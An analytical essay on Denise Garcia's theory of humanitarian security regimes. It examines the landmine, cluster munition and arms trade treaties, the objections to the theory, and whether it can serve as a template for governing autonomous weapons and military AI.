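# Denise Garcia's "Humanitarian Security Regimes" as a Template for Governing Military AI

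## Garcia's theory and the three treaties behind it

A humanitarian security regime is a set of international norms, rules and institutions that restricts weapons, military technology or conduct in war in order to reduce human suffering and protect victims. The political scientist Denise Garcia introduced the term in *Humanitarian security regimes* (2015), an article in *International Affairs*, to explain three treaties: the 1997 convention that bans anti-personnel landmines, the 2008 convention that bans cluster munitions, and the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty, which sets conditions on transfers of conventional weapons. She wanted to know what had made them possible, since several of the most powerful states stayed outside the first two. Her theory bears on the governance of military AI because she thought similar regimes could cover other weapons, including autonomous weapons, which campaigners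 call "killer robots" and which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention.

Campaigners and lawyers call the wider movement humanitarian disarmament. In *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic credits the movement with five agreements so far: the three Garcia studied, a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and a political declaration on the use of explosive weapons in populated areas.

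### Regimes, the law of war and the consensus rule

In the study of international relations, a regime is the set of norms, rules and institutions that states accept in one area of their dealings with each other, such as trade or the protection of the ozone layer. Besides treaty text, it includes regular meetings, reporting habits and a shared sense of what a respectable government does, so it can influence a state that never signed a treaty. Garcia complained that scholars had explained environmental and economic regimes at length but had paid much less attention to regimes about weapons.

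Weapons treaties build on international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that limits how states and armed groups fight. Its core is the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has ratified, and two Additional Protocols of 1977. The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and to aim only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan an attack to take practical steps to spare civilians, such as checking the target, choosing a less harmful weapon and giving warning. The first Additional Protocol also forbids weapons that cause "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", and its Article 36 requires a state that develops a new weapon to determine whether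 using it would break the law.

These rules apply to every weapon but mention hardly any by name, so a government can argue that landmines are lawful as long as its soldiers lay them carefully. Critics can't easily rebut that argument using the general law. They have to show that the weapon harms civilians however it is realistically used, and then get states to write a specific rule.

Since 1980, states have usually negotiated limits on particular weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with a separate protocol for each type of weapon. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists protocols restricting incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war, among others. Any party may propose a new protocol, but the CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), two UNODA officials, explain in *Revisiting consensus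 in multilateral disarmament negotiations* that consensus differs from unanimity because it requires only that no state formally objects, so a government can let a text pass while disliking parts of it. But a single objection can block a decision, and some states now describe the rule as a de facto veto.

The veto extends to procedure. Varella (2024) reports in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that in November 2024 Russia agreed to confirm the rules for the CCW's annual meeting only if the parties restricted the role of observers, so the parties met informally. In the UN General Assembly, by contrast, members can vote. By Ebo and Prizeman's count, the Assembly's disarmament committee voted on 49 of the 63 proposals it adopted at the eightieth session. The sponsors of all three of Garcia's treaties got their text by bypassing the consensus rule.

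### What the theory claims

Garcia defines humanitarian security regimes as "driven by altruistic imperatives". They may ban a category of weapon or restrict a technology or a kind of behaviour, and they centre on preventing civilian casualties and upholding the rights of survivors. A landmine ban, for example, is supposed to protect people such as farmers in Cambodia. Traditional arms control, in her account, regulates weapons according to military necessity and economic benefit, and it protects the security of the states that own them, as when two rivals limit their missiles.

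This puts her at odds with the main explanation of why regimes exist. On what she calls the functional view, states build regimes because they benefit from cooperating. Each state would gain if all followed a rule, but none can be sure that the others will, and a regime reduces that uncertainty. The states that design it expect to benefit most. Norway's interest in unexploded bomblets in Lebanese orchards is hard to explain this way. Garcia argues that functional theories leave out the wish to prevent suffering, and that success should be measured by the effect on people's lives.

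Garcia's boldest claim is that making a humanitarian regime changes what governments take their national interest to be, because the new norm becomes part of what they count as security. Many theorists instead take a state's interests as given and ask what bargain will satisfy them. Garcia expects some of this effect even on governments that refuse to join. "They may not join the treaty, but the treaty will join them," an activist in Geneva told her. This is hard to prove, because a government that gives up a weapon may have changed its mind about its security or may have decided that refusing had become too embarrassing, and the two look much the same from outside.

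She names three conditions for the emergence of such a regime, and pairs each with a characteristic that the finished regime displays.

The condition she usually places earliest is "marginalization and delegitimization", or delegitimization for short. Weapons have legitimacy because legal and political frameworks once gave it to them, and they can gradually lose it until people see them as wrong and then as illegal. The matching characteristic is a set of effects-based goals. Supporters of a ban talk about amputees, lost farmland and the load on hospitals, and they try to focus the negotiation on these harms rather than on the weapon's usefulness to armies.

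Multilevel agency is her name for the way states, campaign groups, international bodies and individuals build a norm together. It has a typical sequence:

1. Somebody produces authoritative knowledge that a problem exists, or soon will.
2. A "champion state" takes up the cause, usually after campaigners have persuaded it.
3. A "core group" of states from several regions forms around the champion. It drafts texts or resolutions and pays for workshops and conferences.
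4. These governments press other governments, while campaigners keep up the pressure from outside.

A related characteristic is the special role of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the neutral guardian of IHL. Garcia calls it a "constituent source of agency" because it publishes medical and legal evidence that governments trust, has access to armed forces that campaign groups lack, and speaks with the moral authority of the Geneva Conventions. Other scholars had treated the ICRC as one member of a network of activists.

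The last element is concern for reputation. Governments want others to see them as normal, law-abiding members of international society, and existing IHL, which Garcia calls the "humanitarian law framework", sets the standard. Campaigners can therefore hold a government to rules it already professes to accept. Garcia cites governments' denials as evidence. Muammar Gaddafi's side promptly denied accusations that its forces had used cluster munitions in the last days of his rule in Libya, and Russia and Georgia reacted similarly to accusations about their 2008 war.

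The conditions overlap a good deal. Delegitimization is largely the work of campaigners and friendly governments, so the first condition is partly a product of the second. The three are probably best read more as parts of one process than as independent tests that a campaign passes or fails.

Garcia drew her evidence from public documents, meetings and negotiations that she observed, and private conversations in Geneva and New York. She held the Geneva conversations over a month each summer for five years, under the Chatham House Rule, which lets listeners use what people say but not reveal who said it. This gave her unusual access to diplomats and campaigners, but several of her claims about influence rest partly on footnotes that nobody else can check. One example is her claim that the ICRC's endorsement rallied some states to the cluster munitions ban. Many of her informants had also helped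 to make the treaties or were working on the next ones. Her account therefore needs to be checked against the public record, which shows that it is wrong in a few places.

### Landmines

The ICRC had been warning governments about mines since the 1950s, with little result. The evidence improved in the early 1990s, when doctors from the ICRC and other organisations began to document the injuries on a global scale. In April 1993 the ICRC's medical division brought experts together in Montreux, Switzerland. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which began in October 1992, used this evidence to argue about the harm mines caused, including annual casualties, fields that nobody could plough and the loss of livestock. Mines had killed animals worth some $6.5 million, according to figures that Garcia cites.

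In 1996 the ICRC also examined the military usefulness of anti-personnel mines, in a study backed by senior commanders. It concluded that mines take a long time to lay and limit an army's own freedom of movement, and that their military value was "far outweighed by the human and social costs". Garcia presents delegitimization as a shift of attention from military utility to suffering. The landmine campaign also disputed the mines' utility, with support from military officers, and a ban is easier to promote when generals say they can manage without the weapon.

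In November 1995 the ICRC departed from its customary neutrality and started a public campaign to stigmatise mines, which Garcia describes as unprecedented for the organisation. In 1996 governments in the CCW finished negotiating an amended protocol on mines, which disappointed those who wanted a ban. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited other countries to write a ban outside the UN, and Canada became the champion state. The core group comprised Canada, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland, most of them middle powers. Australia and the United States accused Axworthy of grandstanding on a matter of national security.

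Without a consensus rule, reluctant states could stay away but not stop the others. The Mine Ban Convention opened for signature on 3 December 1997 and entered into force on 1 March 1999. It bans the use, production, transfer and stockpiling of anti-personnel mines and obliges its parties to clear mined land. It also calls on parties "in a position to do so" to help with the care and rehabilitation of victims, which Garcia identifies as a first in international law. In her view, that clause makes the treaty humanitarian in substance as well as in motive.

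### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a container, dropped from an aircraft or fired from the ground, that scatters dozens or hundreds of bomblets over a wide area. Those that fail to explode lie in fields and gardens and act much like landmines. Concern about cluster munitions dates from the 1960s, but armies valued them more than mines. Garcia puts their share of American artillery ammunition at 80 per cent. Their military value makes the 2008 ban harder for her theory to explain than the ban on landmines.

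The 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah prompted negotiations for a treaty on cluster munitions. Garcia writes that the Israeli army fired about 4 million "cluster bombs" into Lebanon. The number must refer to bomblets, since Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation, calculates that a 1 per cent failure rate would have left roughly 40,000 duds there. In November 2006 the CCW's parties met to review the convention and could agree only on further discussion. On 17 November Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced that his country would host its own conference. Forty-nine governments came to Oslo the following February, and all but Japan, Poland and Romania promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008.

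The promise had a hole in it. It covered cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", and the organisers deliberately left open which ones those were. John Borrie (2009), in *Unacceptable Harm*, a history of the negotiations that draws on more than ninety recorded interviews, shows how much turned on this. Several governments at the table owned modern cluster munitions with a self-destruct mechanism and hoped to ban only the old, unreliable kinds. (Borrie worked at a UN research institute and took part in many of the meetings, and Norway paid for the book.)

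Their best example was the M85, an Israeli-designed bomblet. Makers' tests had shown failure rates as low as 1 per cent, which persuaded many countries, including Norway, to buy it, according to Norwegian People's Aid and others. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) compared such test results with what clearance teams were finding in southern Lebanon. King was a bomb-disposal expert, Dullum a scientist at Norway's defence research establishment and Østern a campaigner, so the study was hard to dismiss as the work of one side. They concluded that the failure rate in combat was probably around 10 per cent, according to Norwegian People's Aid, which published the study. Dullum had already presented preliminary results to a meeting of experts in April 2007. Borrie relates that when someone asked why armies did not test bomblets under more realistic conditions, Dullum said that doing so regularly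 would leave Norway with a large unexploded-ordnance problem.

The three presented their report in Vienna in December 2007, at a conference for which 138 countries had registered. The report mattered because the draft had changed. *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (Borrie 2008) describes how the text for Vienna dropped the words about unacceptable harm, treated cluster munitions as banned in general, and left a few blank spaces for exceptions. A government that wanted to keep a weapon now had to argue for an exception, and because of the M85 figures it could no longer rely on the most popular argument. This is the clearest instance in any of the three cases of Garcia's "authoritative knowledge" having an identifiable effect. In Dublin, on 30 May 2008, 107 governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

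Garcia misidentifies the states that led the process. She names fifteen "like-minded core states", including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Canada and Australia. According to Borrie, the core group was Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru. Garcia's fifteen are exactly the states he lists as a different bloc, the "like-minded" states. Most of these were military allies of the United States, and many did not want a complete ban. They worried about losing newer weapons and about whether their soldiers could still operate alongside American forces. Garcia notes the second worry herself, which is hard to reconcile with the leading role she gives these states.

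The error matters because Garcia's model has the core group pushing other states, and these were the states that had to be pushed. Still, the corrected history may help her case. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Cluster munitions*, a teaching text, reports that Australia, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom opposed a comprehensive ban until the very end and then ratified one that covered every cluster munition they possessed. Britain had been among the largest users of the weapon. Its delegation at Oslo in February 2007 wanted a transition period in which owners could keep banned stocks, but by the signing ceremony in December 2008 its foreign secretary, David Miliband, was celebrating a new norm.

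The same text explains the reversal by saying that these governments were "rhetorically entrapped" because, having accepted that the issue was humanitarian, they could not find a respectable way to hold out. That is good evidence for reputational concerns but weaker evidence for Garcia's larger claim about interests, since an entrapped government's interests may not have changed.

### The Arms Trade Treaty

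The third treaty regulates transfers between countries of eight categories of conventional arms, from battle tanks to rifles, but doesn't ban any of them. A state may not authorise a transfer that would break a UN arms embargo or its other international obligations, or one that it knows would serve genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. Garcia says that in this case it was the absence of regulation that lost legitimacy. That stretches the idea of delegitimization, and the treaty looks more like the regulatory arms control that she contrasts with humanitarian security regimes. She includes it because its first article names the reduction of human suffering as a purpose, which no earlier arms treaty had done.

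The idea for the Arms Trade Treaty began with a group of Nobel peace laureates in the 1990s, and Amnesty International, Oxfam and a network of smaller organisations later built a campaign around it. Garcia dates the breakthrough to 2004, when the British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, offered his support. Britain became the champion state. According to the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, by 2012 the lead sponsors of the General Assembly's resolution on the treaty were Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Finland, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. That spread of regions is close to what Garcia's model predicts. Three studies that circulated at the UN in the autumn of 2007 provided the authoritative knowledge. One estimated that armed conflict had cost Africa about $300 billion since 1990, or some $18 billion a year, roughly what the continent received in aid.

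Unlike the other two, the Arms Trade Treaty negotiation stayed inside the UN, and for years it proceeded by consensus. A four-week conference in July 2012 ended without a text, which Garcia blames on American opposition. A second conference, in March 2013, also failed, mainly because North Korea, Syria and Iran objected, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Votes to Adopt Arms Trade Treaty* (2013). Supporters then took the finished text to the General Assembly, where Mexico spoke on behalf of 89 states, according to the Assembly's record of the debate. The Assembly adopted the treaty by majority vote on 2 April, five days after the conference closed, with the same three states voting against.

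Garcia gives the number of votes for the Arms Trade Treaty as 154 in one place and 155 in another. UNODA (2013) reports the official tally as 154 to 3 with 23 abstentions. Angola and Cape Verde said afterwards that they had meant to vote yes. Reuters' *UN overwhelmingly approves global arms trade treaty* (2013) reports that diplomats counted 155 to 3 with 22 abstentions because the system had recorded Angola as abstaining.

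The Arms Trade Treaty opened for signature on 3 June 2013 and entered into force on 24 December 2014, nearly nineteen months later. The Mine Ban Convention took fifteen months, so Garcia's own dates contradict her statement that the Arms Trade Treaty entered into force faster than any earlier arms control treaty.

She attaches more weight to the conduct of the United States, which cast the only vote against the Assembly's first resolution on the subject in 2006 but voted for the treaty in 2013. Garcia considers a major arms exporter's acceptance of a humanitarian standard one of the two most significant features of the process. It fits her claim that regime-making changes how a state sees its interests. But Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush between the two votes, and that would explain the change at least as well.

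## The case for extending the theory to autonomous weapons

Garcia extends her theory to autonomous weapons in only a few sentences of the 2015 article. In the conclusion, she writes that the emerging regimes, in particular those on nuclear weapons and killer robots, "already fulfil most of the conditions" for their rise. She doesn't assess killer robots against each condition or say which conditions were still unmet. She comes closer to doing this for nuclear weapons, which take up most of the closing pages.

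She also names the main obstacle. Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions had recent casualties to document. For the emerging regimes there was "either no recent use or no use at all", which would make the work of activists and champion states "substantially harder". She says this of a group of weapons that includes explosive weapons in populated areas, although she mentions the war in Syria on the same page. It was most true of killer robots, because there were no survivors who could speak about them at conferences. Opponents of nuclear weapons could call on survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and point to the effects of years of testing.

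A campaign against autonomous weapons was beginning to form. In April 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, reported on robotic weapons and called on governments to commit to obeying IHL and human rights law in all their work on these weapons. Garcia cites his report for her definition of a killer robot. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots started the same year and had 64 member organisations in 28 countries by late 2017, according to Garcia's essay *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017), in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*. Governments began informal talks in the CCW in 2014 and moved to a formal group of experts in 2017, as the think tank CNAS recounts in *The Lethal Autonomous Weapons Governmental Meeting* (2017).

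"Most of the conditions" was therefore a generous assessment. Garcia names no champion state or core group on the issue of killer robots in 2015. The ICRC, which has a special role in her theory, was still not asking for a treaty in 2017. It wanted states to keep human control over the use of force. She expected the talks to "continue on into negotiations", but states at the formal meeting in November 2017 agreed only to keep talking.

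### Acting before there are victims

Garcia addresses the lack of victims at scattered points in the article. She counts evidence that a problem "may materialize in the future" as authoritative knowledge, which allows for a campaign against a weapon that nobody has used.

Garcia's legal basis is the precautionary principle, which is best known from environmental law. Under this principle, anyone planning an activity that may cause irrevocable damage should take steps to prevent it, even if the science is uncertain. In her summary, the principle also moves the burden of proof onto the activity's supporters, who have to consider alternatives, and gives the people affected a part in the decision. She concedes that this is still what the law ought to be, though she thinks it is becoming customary law.

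Garcia finds two applications of the principle in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions: the rules on precautions in attack, and the duty under Article 36 to review new weapons. Article 36 supports her case less than she suggests. It bans nothing and leaves each government to judge its own weapons, usually in secret. At the 2017 meeting, China, Russia and the United States argued that such reviews were enough and that no new treaty was needed. Garcia had changed her assessment by then. In *Future arms, technologies, and international law* (2016), she called the Article 36 duty "not sufficient" because only a handful of states carry out reviews regularly.

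Garcia's best evidence that states will act early is the ban on blinding lasers. The CCW's parties adopted it as a protocol in 1995, before any army had used such a weapon in war, and she quotes China's statement that this had never happened before. The ICRC had campaigned for the ban, whereas it protested against poison gas only in 1918, almost three years after the gas was first used. Garcia cites the United States as a country that respected the laser ban without joining the protocol, but her example was out of date by 2015, because the United States had joined in 2009.

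### Whether blinding lasers are a good precedent

In 2015, *Precedent for Preemption*, a report by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic, proposed the ban on blinding lasers as the model for a ban on killer robots. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof responded that November in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof 2015). She agrees that the laser ban is by far the most successful ban on a new weapon, since no state has ever used a blinding laser in armed conflict, but she denies that this success will transfer to a ban on killer robots.

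Crootof combined her own historical study of weapons bans with a similar one by Sean Watts to identify twelve factors that make a ban more likely to succeed. States more readily give up a weapon that is ineffective or replaceable, resembles something already regulated, is not yet in service, wounds people needlessly, or can't be aimed at soldiers alone. A ban is also more likely to succeed if it is clear and narrow, if outsiders can detect violations, and if it has public anger and willing governments behind it. She thinks only one of the twelve factors, public engagement, favours a ban on autonomous weapons.

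Lasers score well on her list. The protocol forbids only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Armies may still use lasers for sighting, even if these sometimes blind people, and they can often get the military effect they want from dazzlers, which blind temporarily. Governments therefore knew exactly how little they were giving up. The protocol even allows them to kill with a laser. *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, a guest post on Just Security, calls this an anomaly and finds the ICRC's medical case, that nothing can replace lost sight, fundamentally flawed. Any early ban risks resting on a flawed case, because its drafters have to guess how bad the harm will be.

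Engineers can add autonomy to many kinds of weapon. It is most valuable where a human could not survive or react in time, so it has no ready substitute. An autonomous gun may wound people in the same way as an ordinary one, and inspectors would struggle to tell from the outside whether a person or a program had chosen the target.

The history of the laser ban partly supports Crootof. In 1988 Sweden proposed to forbid the use of lasers as anti-personnel weapons, while accepting rangefinding and incidental blinding. The proposal failed in both Geneva and New York, according to an American legal memorandum that the ICRC reproduces in *United States, Memorandum of Law*. The ban states accepted seven years later was narrower. But the memorandum had cited Sweden's failure as a sign that governments did not support a prohibition, and that soon stopped being true. Crootof's point that most states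 developing autonomous weapons were uninterested in or opposed to a ban may also become outdated.

The laser ban also stopped work that a major power was paying for. Drollette (2014) recounts that the US Air Force openly funded research on destroying eyes at a distance until the mid-1990s, and that in 1995 Human Rights Watch identified at least ten American programmes of concern. The research also meant that delegates understood the effects of the device they were discussing, whereas governments in 2015 could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was.

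*Precedent for Preemption* replied that the revolutionary character of autonomous weapons makes an early ban more pressing. Crootof points out that this concerns how much the world needs a ban and leaves open whether governments would accept one. Her own checklist is weaker than it looks, though, because it doesn't weight its factors. States agreed to ban cluster munitions even though the weapons were effective and in service. Many of the largest military powers did not join the ban, so how far this example counts against her depends on what one means by a successful ban.

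On balance, Crootof is right about the precedent. The laser protocol proves that states can ban a weapon before its first use in war, but it provides little evidence of whether they will give up a broad and useful capability. Advocates often cite another early ban, an 1899 rule against projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas, but it did not keep gas out of the First World War. Crootof is not against new law, however, and would prefer a framework convention on autonomous weapons, with separate protocols on matters such as accountability and proliferation.

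### From killer robots to military AI

Garcia's 2016 article offers a way around part of the problem of scope. She writes that earlier treaties listed categories of weapon, but that a treaty on autonomous weapons should prohibit "the delegation of authority to kill to machines". Such a rule wouldn't need a list of devices or become obsolete with each new model. It would still be hard to verify, since the same drone might be used in compliance with the rule one day and in violation of it the next.

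Garcia also introduces the concept of "preventive security governance", which means writing down specific global norms, derived from existing law, for areas with no rules or only vague ones. She applies it to armed drones and cyberattacks as well as autonomous weapons. She admits that the historical record offers little support for her case, writing that "it is very hard to create global momentum without evidence of existing problems." She also notes that the two early bans she counts, on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, dealt with weapons designed to cause superfluous injury, which is not the usual objection to autonomous weapons.

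Her justification also changes. The purpose is now to reduce uncertainty, and she argues that regulation is in states' interest because it makes them all safer. This argument is sensible when there are no victims yet, but it is close to the functional theory she had set out to replace a year earlier.

The 2016 article is stronger on law. Garcia argues that even a machine that obeyed IHL would breach other rules, above all the right to life under human rights law, which also covers policing. This objection doesn't depend on whether a machine could ever tell a soldier from a civilian, a question that had dominated much of the debate and that better software might settle. She adds that nobody could be held responsible if no human made the final decision. That seems too strong for governments, which are responsible for the conduct of their armed forces under the law of state responsibility, which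 she discusses, but it is more plausible for individual commanders and programmers.

In her 2017 essay, Garcia used her 2015 framework as a plan of action. She wrote that the involvement of campaign groups made autonomous weapons "a humanitarian issue rather than an arms control question". She asked the ICRC to endorse a ban, as it had for landmines, and wanted negotiations to move to a forum that decides by majority. She also proposed that a permanent member of the Security Council, such as France, become the champion state. By her count, more than 100 states wanted a legally binding instrument, but only 22 supported a preventive prohibition.

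Garcia argued that time was short by listing systems already in service with worrying degrees of autonomy, including Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets. That example rather helps Crootof's case, because few governments would give up a defence that protects their own towns. A campaign that treats such systems as warnings needs to explain which systems its ban would cover.

Garcia's next writings treat the subject as an arms race. In *The Artificial Intelligence Arms Race*, Haner and Garcia (2019) name the United States, China, Russia, South Korea and the European Union as the leading competitors in autonomous weapons, and warn that the technology could spread to terrorists and strengthen authoritarian rulers. In *Artificial Intelligence Wars* (2021), Garcia criticises an American government commission for recommending competition in AI, and compares its strategy with the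 Cold War build-up to 70,000 nuclear weapons. She wanted the United States to be the champion state under its new president, Joe Biden, although it had been one of the states that advocates had to work around in the landmine and cluster munition cases.

She also changed her mind about civilian technology. In 2017 she reported, with apparent approval, the technology companies' assurance that a ban would not hold back useful AI because military and civilian applications were distinct. In her *Nature* column *Stop the emerging AI cold war*, Garcia (2021) stresses instead that AI, unlike nuclear arms, is already everywhere in civilian life, which makes the risk that civilian tools will be used militarily much higher. Landmine campaigners did not face this difficulty because mines have no civilian market.

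Her book *The AI Military Race* (2023) has the widest title, but most of it concerns autonomous weapons. Allison Pytlak, who reviewed it for *Global Policy* in *Book Review*, took its central demand to be a treaty prohibiting them, and warned that readers who want a broader account of AI in armed forces may find it limiting. (Pytlak had served on the steering committee of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and Garcia is vice-chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists that lobbies on the same issue.) The book argues for "common good governance", in which governments and other bodies jointly produce benefits for everyone, and draws on agreements about the ozone layer, the oceans and outer space as well as weapons. Garcia gives five requirements for the cooperation this needs:

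- authoritative knowledge
- precautionary frameworks
- communities of experts
- transnational campaign networks
- cooperation to promote urgency

Precaution was a supporting argument in 2015 and is now a requirement. The list of conditions no longer includes delegitimization and reputation, two of the original three.

Garcia (2025) turns fully to military AI at large in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*. By then she was also a member of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. The chapter mainly covers decision-support software, which analyses intelligence and recommends actions to commanders. She fears that it leaves people too little time to think, that they will trust it too readily, and that rival systems could drive a crisis out of control. She considers AI in nuclear command the gravest danger, because it could raise false alarms or make a state doubt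 that it could still retaliate after an attack.

For these uses, Garcia recommends confidence-building measures, transparency, legal accountability, technical safeguards and oversight that includes groups outside government. She does not propose a ban. Most of her recommendations are typical of traditional arms control, which she had contrasted with humanitarian regimes ten years earlier. They suit the problem because an army can use the same software to plan an ambulance route or an air strike, which would make a prohibition hard to draft. But this also means her original theory covers only part of what she now worries about.

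Garcia has also become more cautious about procedure. She says that treaty talks could move to the more inclusive General Assembly, but that the major military powers may then not take part. She now expects leadership to come from middle powers and small states rather than from France or the United States.

### The humanitarian case in 2026

Lawyers and campaigners in the humanitarian disarmament movement still argue for a preventive treaty, and more confidently than Garcia's recent work might suggest. Bonnie Docherty and her colleagues interviewed fourteen campaigners for a 2026 guide from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, and argue in it that a treaty on autonomous weapons would keep an emerging technology from causing ethical, legal, accountability and security problems. It would also show that the movement can deal with new weapons as well as old ones. They add that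 biased algorithms could lead such weapons to discriminate by race. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to complete their discussions "with a view to future negotiations". The clinic presents the vote as progress despite the current hostile politics, including the withdrawal of five states from the Mine Ban Convention.

Campaigners can also now point to a government that refused a specific limit. On 27 February 2026 the US Department of Defense rejected the AI company Anthropic's conditions, which barred it from using the company's products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. Human Rights Watch, in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), took the decision as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. One contract dispute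 can't establish that, but it does show that a supplier's terms give little protection if the customer won't accept them.

The Harvard guide advises campaigners to supplement the humanitarian message with appeals to national interest, for example that a ban keeps a weapon out of an enemy's arsenal and lowers the risk of escalation. Garcia had been making a similar argument since 2016. The guide also presents evidence of harm, which she lacked in 2015. It cites civilian casualties from armed drones in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, and from weapons that Israel used in Gaza with AI-based decision support, and treats these as a warning of what autonomous weapons would do. However, decision-support software recommends targets to people, so a treaty confined to autonomous weapons would not cover it.

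## Whether the three treaties bear the theory out

Garcia's plan for autonomous weapons depends on her explanation of the earlier treaties. If governments gave up landmines and cluster munitions because of the harm to civilians, campaigners have reason to try the same method on other weapons. But the method will probably fail with a weapon that armies want if governments gave up only what they no longer needed.

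### The realist objection

Realists in international relations hold that states put their own security first because no higher authority will protect them. A government that expects a war won't give up a useful weapon while its enemy keeps it. A ban should therefore attract mainly states that have a powerful ally, a good substitute for the weapon or no dangerous neighbour. The membership of the Mine Ban Convention fits this fairly well. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas never joined, and most of them have a hostile border to defend. On this view, most of the states that joined could already manage without mines, so the treaty changed little.

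Power also affects which treaties get negotiated. In *Changing History*, the political scientist Jennifer Erickson observes that the states with the strongest armed forces tend to have the best voting and agenda-setting rights in international institutions, so they can block an agreement or keep it from being discussed. These states have usually been the most reluctant to restrict conventional weapons, so smaller states and campaign groups have taken the initiative. Erickson still leaves small states some power. She contrasts "control power" with "protean power", the influence that comes from improvising in uncertain conditions, and argues that protean power has changed what control power is worth. Moving a negotiation out of the CCW looks like this kind of improvisation, though it avoids a veto only by leaving the objecting state outside the treaty.

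Garcia lists several of these objections. One is that great powers either gain from humanitarian treaties or reaffirm their sovereignty by not ratifying them. She also cites the legal scholars Matthew Waxman and Kenneth Anderson, who were writing about autonomous weapons, for the view that weapons bans do not work.

### Whether the banned weapons were useful

Garcia's evidence on military utility is mixed. In a footnote on landmines and cluster munitions, she writes that "both were banned despite having recognized military utility", which would count heavily against the realists. Yet she also says that the ICRC's studies showed mines were not indispensable, and that senior commanders endorsed the "inutility" of cluster munitions as the final negotiations opened in Dublin in May 2008. If those commanders were right, the states that joined gave up little, and a realist can explain the cluster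 munitions ban without appealing to humanitarian motives.

The two claims are compatible if military opinion changed during the campaigns, and the political scientist Margarita Petrova makes a case that it did. Her *Banning Obsolete Weapons or Reshaping Perceptions of Military Utility* (2010) traces the arguments over both weapons and finds that campaigners changed how people understood military usefulness. By publicising the harm and questioning the benefit, they made a routine practice controversial. Armies then had to prove that the weapon was necessary and safe, where before critics had to prove that it was not. Petrova therefore rejects the assumption that states ban only obsolete weapons, or cheap ones that help weak fighters against strong armies. She treats disputes over a weapon's effectiveness as part of the struggle to ban it.

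Petrova's account fits the M85 study's effect on the cluster munitions talks. It also shows that realists sometimes argue in a circle, calling a weapon useless because states agreed to ban it. Her account is weaker on who was persuaded, since Russia, China and the United States, which Garcia names as the biggest producers of cluster munitions, heard the same evidence and kept theirs. To separate the two explanations, it would help to have a case in which the threat to a state grows while the weapon and the arguments against it stay much the same. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 came close to being such a case.

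### The critical objection

Other scholars accept that campaigners had influence but doubt that it made war more humane. Garcia cites Keith Krause's worry that separate disarmament initiatives may defeat the larger goal of reducing the world's weapons. In *Leashing the Dogs of War*, Krause treats arms control as a way of governing the means of violence, with practices aimed at institutions and the people who hold weapons as well as the weapons themselves. On this view, banning one weapon can leave most of the system unchanged.

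Neil Cooper's *Humanitarian Arms Control and Processes of Securitization* (2011) places the bans on landmines and cluster munitions in a long history of "pariah" weapons, which societies single out while treating other weapons as legitimate. He argues that the campaigns against the two weapons succeeded because they matched the language that Western governments used to justify military intervention and modern high-tech weapons. A government that claims to fight precisely and for humanitarian ends can easily condemn a weapon that maims farmers years later. Meanwhile, Cooper says, governments came to treat the trade in major conventional weapons as less of a security problem, and regulation of that trade suffered.

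The Convention on Cluster Munitions offers him some support. Its definition of a cluster munition leaves out weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation devices. Only armies with advanced technology are likely to own such weapons. Arms makers also used humanitarian language to sell their products. Petrova cites a *Boston Globe* headline from April 2003 about the manufacturer Textron "making a more humane bomb".

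Petrova (2018) nevertheless disagrees with Cooper. In *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique*, she argues that campaigners compared what armies said about their weapons with what the weapons did, and used the armies' own legal principles against them, a method she calls immanent critique. It left the laws of war largely unchallenged, as the critics complain, but it moved decisions about force from a closed circle of commanders and diplomats into public debate. She concludes that the resulting treaties restrained American policy and undermined its legitimacy.

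Cooper probably explains better than Garcia why these weapons became targets and fighter aircraft did not. His claim that the bans helped to legitimise other weapons is harder to establish, because nobody knows how strictly governments would have regulated those weapons without the bans. The Arms Trade Treaty, adopted two years after his article, does cover major weapons. But *Controlling weapons circulation in a postcolonial militarised world*, a study that draws on observation among the treaty's campaigners, disputes that the treaty was a victory for human security over militarism. It finds that militarism changed form and became more entrenched.

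### Restraint outside the treaties

Garcia offers three replies to the sceptics. The first is that demands for humane rules are growing even where self-interest prevails, and that local and regional bodies act when great powers don't. The second is that recording real improvements in people's lives helps scholars of international relations reason about ethics. Neither reply explains why governments accepted the bans. The third, which is more important, is that a new norm restrains even states that never joined the treaty.

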